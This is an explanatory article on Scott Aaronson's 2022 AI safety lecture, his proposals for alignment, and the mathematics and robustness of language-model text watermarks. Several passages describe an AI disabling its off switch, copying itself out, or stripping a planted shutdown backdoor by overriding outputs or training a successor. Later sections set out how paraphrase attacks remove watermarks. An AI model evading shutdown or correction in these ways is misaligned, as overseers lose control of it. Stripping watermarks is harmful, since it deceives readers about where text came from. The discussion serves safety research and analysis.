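# Scott Aaronson's 2022 AI safety lecture and the dispute over watermarking GPT text

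## What Aaronson said about AI safety in November 2022

In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, the edited transcript of a talk on how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. He set out a view of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. He also described a way to watermark text from GPT, OpenAI's language model, by hiding a statistical signal in its choice of words so that OpenAI could recognise the text later. He acknowledged that paraphrasing the text with another AI would defeat the watermark, and much of the later dispute is over whether a removable watermark is worth having.

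### The speaker and the occasion

Aaronson is a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who has worked on the theory of quantum computers for about 25 years. In the spring of 2022, OpenAI invited him to take a year's leave to think about the foundations of AI safety. He told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP in 2023 that he was doubtful at first, because he had studied AI for only a year or two in graduate school, around 2000, and knew of people far better qualified.

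OpenAI's staff had in mind theorems about interactive proofs, in which a weak but honest verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. The answers let the verifier tell with near certainty whether the prover's claim is true. The most famous result, IP = PSPACE, is that such questioning can settle every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. With a human as the verifier and a superhuman AI as the prover, this looks like a model of what alignment needs. Aaronson (2025) recalled in *Theory and AI Alignment* that his leave eventually lasted two years.

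Aaronson gave the lecture five months into his work at OpenAI, to the university's Effective Altruism club. Effective altruists try to use evidence to find out how to do the most good, and many of them rank AI among the greatest threats to humanity. The timing was awkward because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had just collapsed, and the movement had been counting on money from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Aaronson had considered entering his ideas in an essay contest run by the FTX Future Fund, which no longer existed. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and when he asked who had tried GPT-3, about half the room raised a hand.

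### How GPT produces text

GPT-3 was a neural network with about 175 billion adjustable numbers. OpenAI trained it on a large share of the public internet by having it predict what comes next, trillions of times. The network's input and output are sequences of tokens, drawn from a set of about 100,000. Each token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.

GPT writes one token at a time. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability might fall on "Paris", whereas after "My favourite colour is" it would be spread over several words. OpenAI's server then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, and the network repeats the process with the lengthened text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the server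 always picks the most likely token. Above zero, the same prompt can produce different text on each run. The watermark makes use of the fact that the draw happens outside the network.

Aaronson admitted that progress in AI had surprised him. He had once thought it was a stupid idea that computing power alone would produce human-level intelligence, but the idea had turned out far more right than he expected. He also warned against basing a case against AI on its mistakes. GPT-3 confidently answered that a two-legged cheetah would outrun a four-legged zebra, but each new version tended to fix the previous one's mistakes. He guessed that perhaps within five years, researchers like him would use such models as assistants, at least to prove the lemmas in their papers. This happened in less than four years, and AI did much more than prove lemmas. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical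 results found by AI. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that they included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for as long as he had known her.

### Why he had stayed away from alignment

Aaronson had followed the alignment movement since about 2006 but kept his distance from it. He could grant that a superintelligent AI might one day decide to kill everyone, and that people would be as helpless against it as chimpanzees are against people. But he asked what anyone wanted him to do about it.

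Aaronson said that science advances only with experiments or, failing those, a rigorous mathematical theory. Quantum computing had relied on theory alone for decades, since one can prove theorems about machines that nobody has yet built. Alignment seemed to him to have neither experiments nor such a theory. Researchers in such a field have no way to learn that they have taken a wrong path, and they risk working on whatever its influential leaders call important. He told Filan that theory and experiment are both external to yourself and can show you when you were wrong.

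GPT-3 and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, had changed this. Aaronson did not think either could endanger the world, but people could now release such systems, see what went wrong, add a safeguard and check whether it worked. Other scientists could recognise the result as progress.

Aaronson's case for learning from GPT is weakest in its step from present systems to the ones that alignment researchers fear. Filan suggested that the frightening problems may appear only in systems clever enough to anticipate their overseers and deceive them. Aaronson answered that deceit would probably develop gradually, like every other ability so far. Someone had asked GPT for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, in a way that a reader of the code would not notice, and GPT produced code with a condition named "not five". Aaronson put that at the level of a preschooler and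 expected to see a schoolchild's version before anything worse. He conceded that if AI went from harmless to secretly plotting in one step, he would agree with the pessimists that the problem sounds impossible. His case therefore holds only if dangerous abilities show themselves early and clumsily, and his evidence for that was the steady improvement of language models at tasks such as school mathematics.

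### "Reform" alignment and its neighbours

Aaronson placed himself among communities that, he said, despise each other, and he warned that he was simplifying radically. People in "AI ethics" worry mainly about current systems: that they will repeat the racism in their training data, or that greedy companies will use them to grow richer still. People in "AI alignment" believe that the main issue is a superintelligence that destroys the world. In their usual story someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the solar system into paperclips. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer of the alignment camp, objected in the comments that his original example concerned loss of control, where an AI ends up with a goal that nobody gave it.)

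Aaronson called the established alignment movement "orthodox" and his own position "Reform". Reform alignment covers the whole range of worries, from existing AIs to speculative future ones, and starts where outsiders can check the progress. He placed the positions along a line, and one reader noticed that Reform was much closer to orthodox alignment than to ethics. Another commenter, the mathematician David Speyer, questioned the line itself. He suggested that alignment people imagine AI harming those who think they are in charge of it, while ethics people imagine it harming those who never had any control. Aaronson partly agreed. In his version, alignment people fear that AI will kill the powerful and the powerless alike, while ethics people see it as one more tool in power struggles they already care about. Speyer had a point, because a scale from near to distant dangers leaves out who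 holds power, and Reform alignment, as Aaronson described it in the lecture, does not address that question.

Aaronson differed more sharply with the orthodox in his response to a commenter, who argued that humanity, facing war and ecological disaster, should commit fully to AI and hope that it saves us. Aaronson found this entirely plausible and compatible with working on AI safety. He wrote that the orthodox tend to treat climate risk as negligible compared with the risk from AI.

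### Eight approaches

Aaronson then listed the main ideas for aligning an AI more capable than people. He thought most of them could now support productive research. He acknowledged their difficulties, though a few came up only in the questions afterwards or in later writing.

1. Off switch: cut the power if things go wrong. A smarter AI will foresee this, and will disable the switch or copy itself across the internet. A broader version of the idea is corrigibility, which means building an AI that accepts correction from people.
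2. Sandboxing: run the AI in a simulated world, or on a computer with no network connection. All the ordinary problems of computer security then apply, since one software bug may let it out.
3. Interpretability: look inside the network, for instance to detect lies. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt had just found that a model prompted to give false answers still represents the true ones in its inner layers. No known principle explains why this works, so it may not generalise, and the "truth" inside may be only what the training data treated as true.
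4. Debate: have several AIs attack each other's arguments while a human judges. He named no difficulty in the lecture. In 2025 he pointed out that the theorems that might support the idea need a mathematically exact claim to argue over.
5. Bootstrapping: use an AI that people already trust to check the next, more powerful one. At some point people may be unable to judge the new system even with all that help.
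6. Interactive proofs and formal verification: prove that the system behaves as it should. Someone must first specify the right behaviour mathematically, and nobody knows how to do that for "not killing humans".
7. A mathematical definition of human values: write down what the AI should maximise. People do not agree on moral values, so it is unclear what to formalise. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, kept asking Aaronson for such a definition in their weekly calls.
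8. Learning values from examples: train the AI on humanity's stories and fables. Present values may be wrong, as the consensus of 1700 on slavery was. Yudkowsky's proposal, "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", would have the AI work out what people would conclude after a discussion of 10,000 years.

One commenter, Bill Benzon, argued that that last proposal was circular, because an AI able to simulate such a discussion would already have to be close to superintelligent, and by then it would either be benevolent or not.

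### The off-switch and Minesweeper

Aaronson wanted to work on projects that addressed a real safety worry, drew on theoretical computer science, and produced something OpenAI could deploy in GPT or another current system. He had feared that no project would meet all three criteria. The watermark was his main project, and he described two others.

One of Aaronson's ideas started from a paper by Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues on planting a secret backdoor in a machine-learning model. Whoever trains the model picks a secret input that makes it produce any output they choose. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, nobody else can find the backdoor in a feasible amount of time, even if they can see every parameter of the model. This is a problem for interpretability, because some of what a network does may stay hidden from any inspection.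 Aaronson proposed that the developers of a powerful AI use such a backdoor for safety, by planting one that shuts the system down or hands control to people when it receives an input that only they know. Even if the AI suspected this and could rewrite its own weights, it should not know how to remove the backdoor without rebuilding itself from scratch, and it might then lose abilities it wants to keep.

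The paper's proof covered only shallow networks with about two layers. When a reader asked why it did not extend to deep ones, Aaronson explained that the obvious constructions fail. If the backdoor's signal bypasses most of the layers, it sticks out and is easy to remove. If the developers plant the backdoor only in the last two layers, whether they can trigger it depends on what the earlier layers do, which nobody understands.

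Three years later, Aaronson raised a deeper objection to his own idea: an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Without ever finding the secret input, an AI could wrap itself in a few lines of code that overwrite any output resembling a shutdown. Or it could train a second AI with the same goals and no backdoor. Aaronson also noted that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa had found technical problems in the original paper. It remains an open question how to define a backdoor that a model can remove only by weakening its abilities more than it wants to. In 2022, Aaronson had taken for granted that removing the backdoor would do such damage.

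Aaronson called the other project "Minesweeper learning", after the computer game in which a player uncovers squares on a grid and loses on hitting a mine. In standard learning theory, a bad query is only wasted. Aaronson wanted a theory for settings where a bad query kills the learner, who must therefore use safe queries to find out which others are safe. The usual methods of reinforcement learning improve by trial and error, so they don't work when the first error is fatal. The theory needs some assumption that connects what one query reveals to the danger of the next, as the numbers on uncovered squares do in Minesweeper. Aaronson asked readers to suggest assumptions that would make the problem neither trivial nor hopeless.

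Deciding whether any safe move exists was known to be NP-hard for some Minesweeper positions (in practice, infeasible on large boards), but such positions may not turn up in ordinary play. A commenter pointed Aaronson to experiments that found a threshold density of mines above which logic alone almost never wins.

Aaronson admitted that the project had no obvious application to AI safety, so it hardly met his own demand that the work address a real safety worry. The closest he came to an application was the case of a developer choosing how large a network to train. A network that is too large might take over the world, but the developer would learn nothing from one that is too small, not even how to defend against larger ones. It is sensible to start tiny and scale up gradually, but he knew of no principled way to decide how gradually.

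### The exchange with Yudkowsky

After the lecture, a listener asked whether all these checks would select for AIs that are good at getting past them. Aaronson agreed, then said that he and Yudkowsky had swapped positions. Yudkowsky had promoted alignment research for years while Aaronson held back, but now Yudkowsky put the chance that AI kills everyone above 99 percent, and Aaronson thought the field was just becoming fruitful. He attributed much of this pessimism to Yudkowsky's reply to every proposal, "yes, but the AI will be smarter than that", which he called a "fully general counterargument". If it was valid, Aaronson argued, nothing could help, so people might as well work on the assumption that it was not, and that AI would arrive slowly enough for them to learn from their failures. He also thought this slower arrival was more likely.

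Yudkowsky, who had coined the phrase, answered in the comments that he did not argue that way. He said that a stupid system is easy to make safe, giving the example of a chip of corundum on his desk, which was not going to destroy the world. In his view, every problem of alignment comes from having to align something smart, so the objection keeps coming up, just as the linearity of quantum mechanics keeps ruling out naive schemes for quantum computers. He thought people could solve the problem if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future that listed the simple methods that turned out to work. He expected disaster because people would not get the fifty years and unlimited retries they had been given in other hard sciences.

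Aaronson asked why Yudkowsky believed even in the textbook, since the arguments in Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* seemed to rule out every future proposal as well as the present ones, and Yudkowsky seemed reluctant to credit any proposal, including his own, with real progress. This is a fair challenge to Yudkowsky's point about intelligence, but a weaker one to his point about retries. That second point is a definite claim about how many failures humanity can survive, and it would be wrong if the early failures are small. The two men's main disagreement is about whether they will be. A commenter, red75prime, asked whether an AI wouldn't also need practice, or a textbook of its own, before it could take over the world without getting caught. Yudkowsky did not return to the thread.

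His view had not softened by August 2026. In a debate with Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers behind the idea of AI debate, he said that current human institutions could not align superhuman AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement, according to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), a record of the event on the forum LessWrong.

Aaronson's reply had also opened a dispute over what counts as an aligned AI. He wrote that Yudkowsky might be hoping for an AI that does not want to kill people, rather than one that wants to but is prevented by its programming. He doubted that this distinction holds, since all of it is programming. He imagined that deep parts of his brain constantly produced impulses to steal and murder, and that his neocortex vetoed every one before it reached speech or action. He asked whether he would then have evil desires that were thwarted, or no such desires at all.

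A commenter signing as "I" replied with an analogy. Suppose a rocket keeps spinning for reasons its designers do not understand, so they add thrusters that exactly cancel the spin. The rocket now flies straight, but nobody knows whether the fix will hold in untested conditions, because nobody knows what causes the spin. Aaronson agreed that this is horrifying engineering and cited the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a real case. But he said that evolution seems to have built people in just this way, with one part proposing and another vetoing, and that there is no example of a mind that works otherwise. "I" replied that a human brain does not look safe either if someone drastically amplifies its intelligence. The human case shows that vetoes can work between roughly equal parts of one mind, but it is no evidence that they keep working as the restrained part grows more capable, which is the case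 that alignment has to deal with.

### Theory and alignment since then

By the end of 2025 Aaronson was running a group in Austin that looks for uses of theoretical computer science in alignment. He wrote that alignment research had made amazing progress, almost all of it empirical, with people trying things, seeing what worked, and publishing bar charts. The fear is that methods backed only by experiments will stop working against a superintelligence. In 2022 he had thought experiments were enough to make alignment a science, but now he wanted theory as well, for much the same reason Filan had given him. He had no systematic answer to what theory could contribute, only a collection of separate problems.

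One of these problems came from Aaronson's former student Paul Christiano. Random neural networks will sometimes produce a given kind of bad output. Christiano conjectures that if a particular network never does, there is a short, checkable proof of that, at least in nearly all cases. Aaronson suspects that the reason may often be inscrutable. Another problem is predicting how a model will behave on inputs unlike any in its training. Every model that a reputable company releases will have told its testers that it loves humans, but the theorems that explain learning on familiar kinds of input are almost no help in predicting whether it will act that way later.

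A few days after posting this, Aaronson wrote that he did not know how to make artificial general intelligence go well. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P ≠ NP conjecture. The next day, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) called the times a "terrifying rollercoaster" and prayed that his children would be glad of the world at the bottom of it.

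## How the watermark works and what can be proved about it

The watermark was the only one of Aaronson's projects at OpenAI that had both a theorem and a working program. He told Filan that the idea came to him in the summer of 2022, partly because trolls on his blog were impersonating people very convincingly and he expected GPT to make that much easier. Most of the misuses he could think of, such as cheating on essays and mass-producing propaganda, depended on hiding GPT's involvement.

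Aaronson considered two other ways to identify text written by GPT. OpenAI could log everything GPT wrote and search the log on request, but a clever questioner might use the answers to learn what other people had been doing with GPT. It could also train a classifier to tell human prose from machine prose. Existing classifiers made mistakes, such as attributing portions of the Bible to a machine, and he expected any given classifier to get worse as language models got better at predicting what people would write. With a watermark, OpenAI would put the evidence into the text as GPT generated it.

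### Choosing the next token

Aaronson's scheme keeps GPT's probabilities and changes only the source of the random numbers the server uses to draw each token. Those numbers come from a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) give the usual definition in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, which is that no efficient algorithm can tell such a function from a truly random one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The function's input is a run of n consecutive tokens, called an n-gram. Aaronson and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, the OpenAI engineer who built the prototype, set n to 5.

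1. The network computes a probability p for every token that could come next, and the temperature setting adjusts these probabilities as usual.
2. For each candidate, the server applies the keyed function to the last four tokens plus the candidate. The result is a number r between 0 and 1.
3. The server computes r^(1/p) for each candidate and picks the one with the largest result.
4. It adds that token to the text and starts again.

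Suppose that after "My favourite colour is" the candidates are "blue" with probability 0.5, "green" with 0.3 and "red" with 0.2, and that the function gives them r values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7. Raising each r to the power of 1 divided by the token's probability gives about 0.36, 0.70 and 0.17, so the server picks "green". The less likely a token is, the higher the power, so an unlikely token is picked only if its r is very close to 1.

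Picking the token with the largest r^(1/p) preserves the probabilities exactly. That token is also the one with the smallest value of −ln r / p. If r is uniformly random between 0 and 1, then −ln r exceeds any given t with probability e^(−t), so it is an exponential random variable with rate 1, the kind that describes how long one waits for a chance event. Dividing by p changes the rate to p. The tokens are therefore like alarm clocks that ring at random moments, each at its own rate p, and the server picks the first to ring. The probability density for a given clock to ring first, at time t, is p·e^(−t), because the rates add up to 1. Integrating over all t gives p, which is the token's probability under ordinary sampling.

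If n were 1, the server would favour the same words everywhere and a user might notice, but if n were very large, one changed word would spoil a long stretch of the signal. Aaronson advised guessing how many words apart someone's changes will be, and making n as large as possible while keeping it below that number.

### Detecting the mark

To check a text, OpenAI computes r for each five-token sequence and adds up the values of ln(1/(1 − r)) to get the detection score.

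Several readers could not see how this was possible. A commenter on the lecture, Opt, pointed out that GPT's probabilities depend on the prompt, which a cheater will delete. Aaronson answered that the server needs the probabilities only when it inserts the watermark. The r values depend only on the key and the tokens in the text. Another commenter, Alexander, asked for an example and wondered how the detector keeps its place in the list of random numbers. There is no list, because the detector computes each number from the text with a keyed function. Alexander's test sentence began "The best way to pass an exam". If each word counts as one token, the detector feeds in "The best way to pass" to get the r for "pass", then "best way to pass an" to get the r for "an". It does the same anywhere in the text. The results match the numbers the server used to choose the tokens, since the same key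 and the same five tokens always give the same output.

If someone wrote the text without the key, the r values are as good as random, and each n-gram adds 1 to the score on average, with a variance of 1. Watermarked text scores higher because the server favoured tokens with a large r. For example, when k candidates are equally likely, the winner has the largest of k random numbers, and its ln(1/(1 − r)) is the longest of k random waiting times that each average 1. The shortest of these times averages 1/k, the next is 1/(k − 1) longer on average, and so on, so the longest averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k.

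Mathematicians call this sum the harmonic number H(k), and in general a chosen token of probability p adds H(1/p) to the score on average. When 1/p is not a whole number, the formula H(x) = ψ(x + 1) + γ replaces the sum, where ψ is the digamma function and γ, about 0.577, is Euler's constant. Aaronson mentioned the digamma function, Euler's constant and factors of π²/6 in the lecture without saying where they came from. The variance of a chosen token's score approaches π²/6 as p gets small.

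A watermarked text of 200 tokens, each chosen with probability 1/2, scores about 300, since H(2) = 1.5. Unmarked text of the same length scores about 200, with a standard deviation of 14, so the gap is about seven standard deviations. If OpenAI set the threshold at 250, about one unmarked text in 2,000 would score above it by chance, and a slightly smaller share of marked texts would score below it.

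### How much text the detector needs

Real text contains fewer open choices than this. The signal depends on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. When a token's probability p is 1, its average score is H(1) = 1, the same as for unmarked text, so there is no signal. After "The ball rolls down the", GPT gives "hill" a probability of more than 99 percent, and the average score for a token with a probability of 0.99 is less than 0.01 above that of unmarked text. A list of the first 200 prime numbers would carry almost no watermark, except perhaps in its spacing.

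Aaronson proved a bound for the general case. If the average entropy per token is δ and one accepts a probability α of a wrong verdict, the number of tokens needed grows like (1/δ²)·log(1/α). The 1/δ term is squared because the extra score grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of the length. If half of the 200 tokens in the example had been certain, the gap would shrink to three and a half standard deviations, and restoring it to seven would take 800 tokens. Reducing the probability of error requires less additional text, since going from one error in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the length.

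Aaronson said that "a few hundred tokens" seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal with Kirchner's prototype. That fits the calculation if the model has a fair number of open choices in ordinary prose. He gave no error rates in the lecture, so the prototype is only a rough check on the theory.

Entropy also depends on the model. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe SynthID-Text, a related watermark from Google DeepMind, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. They note that larger and more advanced models tend to have lower entropy over the next token, and that training on human feedback can lower it further. Detecting the watermark may therefore require longer texts from better models.

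Program code is a harder case. A reader of Aaronson's August 2026 post *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* asked whether code has enough entropy for a watermark. Aaronson thought most code has plenty, since a programmer can choose variable names and whitespace, and can write a+b or b+a. The reader replied that automatic formatters fix the whitespace and that models copy the conventions of the surrounding code. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) partly supports the reader, saying that code generally carries less of the watermark than some other kinds of text.

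### A stronger guarantee

Aaronson's proof treats the r values as fresh random numbers, but the same n-gram always gives the same r. A user who sends the same prompt twice under the same key therefore gets the same answer. Wang (2025), in *Lecture 16 Watermarking GenAI (Part 3) and Beyond*, describes a homework exercise at the University of California, San Diego, in which students applied Aaronson's scheme to DNA sequences. In one correct solution the watermarked model produced only four different sequences, and in another only one. The scheme preserves the model's probabilities on average over all possible keys, but a company runs its model with a particular key. The students got more variety by drawing the first 20 tokens with true randomness.

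Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved a theorem based on a similar idea. Their server starts by sampling normally and counts how much randomness has gone into the text so far. They call this count the empirical entropy, and each token of probability p adds log₂(1/p) bits to it. Once the count is high enough that the same passage will almost certainly never occur again, the server feeds the passage into the keyed function and uses the outputs to choose the tokens that follow. The patterns therefore almost never repeat.

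Christ and colleagues proved three properties:

- Undetectability: without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell the watermarked model from the original, even if it can send as many prompts as it likes and choose each one in the light of earlier answers.
- Completeness: with the key, one can detect any unbroken stretch of output that has enough empirical entropy.
- Soundness: text that someone wrote independently of the key has only a negligible chance of triggering the detector.

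The first and third hold for any language model and any text. They say Aaronson's scheme was indistinguishable from ordinary sampling only if nobody saw two outputs that shared a long enough run of tokens. The third is a guarantee against false accusations, which they considered completely unacceptable. The proof needs only the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The drawback is that the detector has to find the opening passage that served as input, so cropping or editing can do more damage than in Aaronson's scheme.

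Aaronson never published a paper on his method. He had promised one in 2022, but he recalled in 2026 that by the time he sat down to write it, the field seemed to have absorbed the scheme and moved past it. The Google DeepMind paper in *Nature* cited the slides of a talk instead. In August 2026, a reader asked where Euler's constant came in, since there would be no paper to consult, and another reader posted an explanation from ChatGPT.

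### The objection that marking spoils the prose

That month Anthropic announced that future Claude models would carry a watermark, and many writers were angry. John Gruber, a well-known Apple blogger, objected at length in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). He argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing and that a model should choose the best word every time. As he described it, the method secretly sorts words into a green list and a red list at each step, then makes the model slightly more likely to pick a green word. If "pineapple" suits a sentence better but "bananas" is on the green list, the model may write "bananas" instead. "By definition it must make text worse," he wrote. The news site 404 Media found the anger understandable and cited the journalism academic Jeff Jarvis, who accused Anthropic of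 treating words as interchangeable.

Gruber described a real method, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. In their scheme, the server raises the probabilities of the green tokens before it draws. This changes what the model is likely to write, and a stronger mark lowers quality more, so Gruber's worry is reasonable for this method. Claude's watermark belongs to the other family, which researchers call distortion-free. If "pineapple" had a 40 percent chance without the watermark, it has a 40 percent chance with it, averaged over keys. One of Aaronson's commenters noticed that the explainer Gruber had relied on demonstrates the green and red lists and mentions distortion-free methods only in passing.

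Aaronson called Gruber an ignoramus on this subject. He said there was never an original document for the watermark to spoil, only probabilities from which the server draws one text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded more patiently. He said many people assume that a model has one true output, so any departure from it must be a loss, and he agreed that this would be correct if models were deterministic. But servers already draw their tokens with pseudorandom numbers, and the watermark only changes the source of those numbers. The software developer Daniel Jalkut argued in Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing* that a watermark could adulterate a text only if someone applied it after the writing was complete.

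In a follow-up that one of Aaronson's commenters quoted, Gruber said he hoped this was true but thought it highly unlikely. He could not see how word choices could hold a detectable signal without affecting the meaning, and he expected the advocates to show examples if they could. But with two equally likely tokens at every step, as in the 200-token example, the model could write 2^200 different texts (a 61-digit number), all equally probable. The key singles out some of these texts, which need not be worse than the others. A single example could not settle the matter, because the unmarked model could have written any watermarked text too.

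Gruber's wish for the best word every time is really an objection to sampling. Setting the temperature to zero would give him the model's likeliest word at every step and leave no randomness to carry a watermark, but people generally find the resulting text worse.

Gruber's objection to how Anthropic defended itself was stronger. The company wrote that after "The weather today was cold and…" it matters little to the reader whether the next word is "overcast" or "grey", which Gruber took as contempt for careful writing. Anthropic did not need to treat the two words as interchangeable, because chance would have decided between them even without the watermark. Its comparison with Monopoly was better. Players who take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a random place, have the same sort of game as players who roll a die, but someone who knows pi can later recognise the sequence.

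### Google's test of quality

SynthID-Text chooses each token by tournament. In each match, two candidates drawn from the model's probabilities compete. The keyed function gives each a score of 0 or 1, and the higher score wins. The server breaks ties at random. The winners meet in further rounds with new scores until one token is left. Over all keys, the two candidates in a match are equally likely to win, so the model's probabilities stay the same. Matches with three or more candidates change the probabilities. For example, a common token that fills two of three places should win two times in three, but both copies get the same score, so it wins less often. Google can use these larger matches where it wants a stronger watermark and accepts some loss of quality.

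Google DeepMind tested the two-candidate version on Gemini, its public chatbot. It sent a random fraction of users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. As a share of all thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01 percent higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02 percent lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

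They also ran a smaller controlled study with Gemma, an openly available Google model. Raters compared watermarked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side for grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. They showed no significant preference on any of the five. Automated benchmarks showed no loss either, and the tournament increased Gemma's time per token by only 0.57 percent.

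Gruber dismissed the thumbs ratings as evidence. He wrote that nobody gives a thumbs-down because a chatbot named bananas instead of pineapple, and that Gemini's prose was already second-rate, so users would hardly notice a further decline. He is right that these ratings would miss a slight change in style. The side-by-side ratings are better evidence against his objection, though the raters were judging explanatory answers from a fairly small model, not literary prose. The main argument that the watermark preserves quality is mathematical, and the experiments mostly confirm that nothing went wrong when Google implemented it.

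The version of SynthID-Text that Google tested preserves the model's probabilities for any single response, but it somewhat reduces the variety between responses, as does Aaronson's scheme. Someone who asks for ten openings to a story may get ten that are more alike than they would be without the watermark. Google could reduce this effect by remembering the contexts it used in earlier responses and not marking them again, but this makes the watermark harder to detect and takes more computing. Aaronson had suggested to Filan that the server could mix watermarked choices with truly random ones, which also weakens the signal.

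## Whether the watermark survives editing and paraphrase

Aaronson said in the lecture that the watermark would survive light editing. The detection score is a sum over n-grams, and most of them stay the same if someone inserts or deletes a few words or rearranges some sentences. But if someone used another AI to paraphrase the text, he said, OpenAI would not be able to detect it.

A listener asked whether watermarking could win in the long run or would be an eternal arms race. Aaronson replied that even defining the task was hard, because catching every rephrasing by another model seems to be "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a general AI. He could imagine an AI that could not avoid writing in a style as unmistakable as Shakespeare's or P. G. Wodehouse's. But he had no intuition about which side would win, and thought detection would be even harder if the AI's parameters were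 public or if anyone could check for the mark.

Only a handful of the 254 comments on the transcript concern watermarking. In one of them, Phil Miller suggested countering paraphrase by putting part of the signal into the structure, tone or meaning of the text, and training a second network alongside GPT to recognise GPT's output. He also suggested comparing tokens at many distances, not only neighbouring ones, so that the mark would survive excerpts and some reordering.

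### How much editing the signal can bear

One can check Aaronson's claim about light edits with the earlier example, in which every token had a probability of 1/2. A watermarked text of T tokens scores on average √T/2 standard deviations above unmarked text, or four standard deviations at 64 tokens.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced red and green lists, uses a threshold of four standard deviations and puts the false positive rate at 3 in 100,000. Aaronson's score produces high values by chance more often, so about one unmarked text in 4,500 would exceed that threshold at 64 tokens. About half of the marked texts of that length would fall short of it, so 64 tokens is a bare minimum.

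Replacing one token changes all five n-grams that contain it. Each changed n-gram gets a new random number and scores like unmarked text. If a fraction f of the n-grams remains unchanged, the excess score shrinks to f times its original size, and the detector needs 64/f² tokens. If someone replaces 10 percent of the tokens at random, an n-gram remains unchanged with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

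| Change to the text | Share of n-grams that survives | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 64 |
| Shuffling sentences of 20 tokens | 0.80 | 100 |
| Replacing 10% of tokens at random | 0.59 | 184 |
| Replacing 30% of tokens at random | 0.17 | about 2,270 |
| Paraphrase that keeps one n-gram in 20 | 0.05 | 25,600 |

Shuffling sentences does little harm to the watermark because a 20-token sentence contains 16 complete five-token n-grams, and only the four that reach back into the previous sentence are lost. Edits in one place also do less damage than scattered ones. Replacing ten adjacent tokens spoils 14 n-grams, while replacing ten that are far apart spoils 50.

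In August 2026 a reader of Aaronson's blog, Michael P, asked whether the mark would survive a student's light editing of an essay. If half the tokens in the essay were certain and the student replaced 10 percent at random, the detector would need about 730 tokens, which many essays exceed. If the student replaced 30 percent, it would need about 9,000. Shorter n-grams would lower these numbers but make the mark easier to notice. With pairs of tokens, 49 percent of the pairs would survive the 30 percent edit, and the 2,270 tokens in the table would fall to 267.

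### Tests of paraphrase

Watermarks held up fairly well in the first thorough tests. In June 2023, in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues marked text from the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA using red and green lists, a different scheme from Aaronson's. They then had GPT-3.5 and Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, rewrite the text. They measured the chance that a marked text scores higher on the watermark detector than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was above 0.999 before rewriting. Afterwards it was still above 0.85 for texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts of 600.

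They also recruited 14 graduate students to try to remove the mark by rewriting passages by hand while keeping the meaning and length, with $100 prizes for the three best. The students weakened the mark more than either machine did, but at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector still found it after about 800 tokens on average. The mark remained detectable because people and machines reuse some of the original phrases when they paraphrase, and a slight surplus of green tokens is enough if the text is long.

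These results probably overstate how well Aaronson's scheme would survive. In most of the tests, each green list depended only on the preceding token, so a surviving pair of tokens carried some signal, whereas Aaronson's detector needs five tokens in a row. A score of 0.9 on their measure also doesn't show how many texts a detector would catch if it were set to almost never accuse an innocent writer. Searching a log of everything the model had written, which Aaronson had considered in 2022, worked at least as well as the watermark against both machines.

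More recent tests are less encouraging. In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) attacked three schemes with 100 prompts each: Google's SynthID, a scheme called Unigram that uses one fixed green list, and a scheme that hides a digital signature anyone can check. They say only that the texts were sufficiently long, and they set no false positive rate. The signature failed every time, even when they only swapped or deleted words. The most successful attack on the other two schemes used a small paraphrasing model, Pegasus, which removed the mark from 23 percent of Unigram texts and 14 percent of SynthID texts.

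Those percentages greatly overstate how well the watermarks survived. Ng and colleagues counted a mark as removed only if the score fell below zero for Unigram or below 0.5 for SynthID. Half of the texts that never had a SynthID mark scored above 0.5, so even perfect removal would have counted as a failure about half the time. Texts with the Unigram mark averaged 8.4 standard deviations above chance, but after the Pegasus paraphrase the average was 0.9 and the highest was 3.5. A detector with a threshold of four would have missed every paraphrased text.

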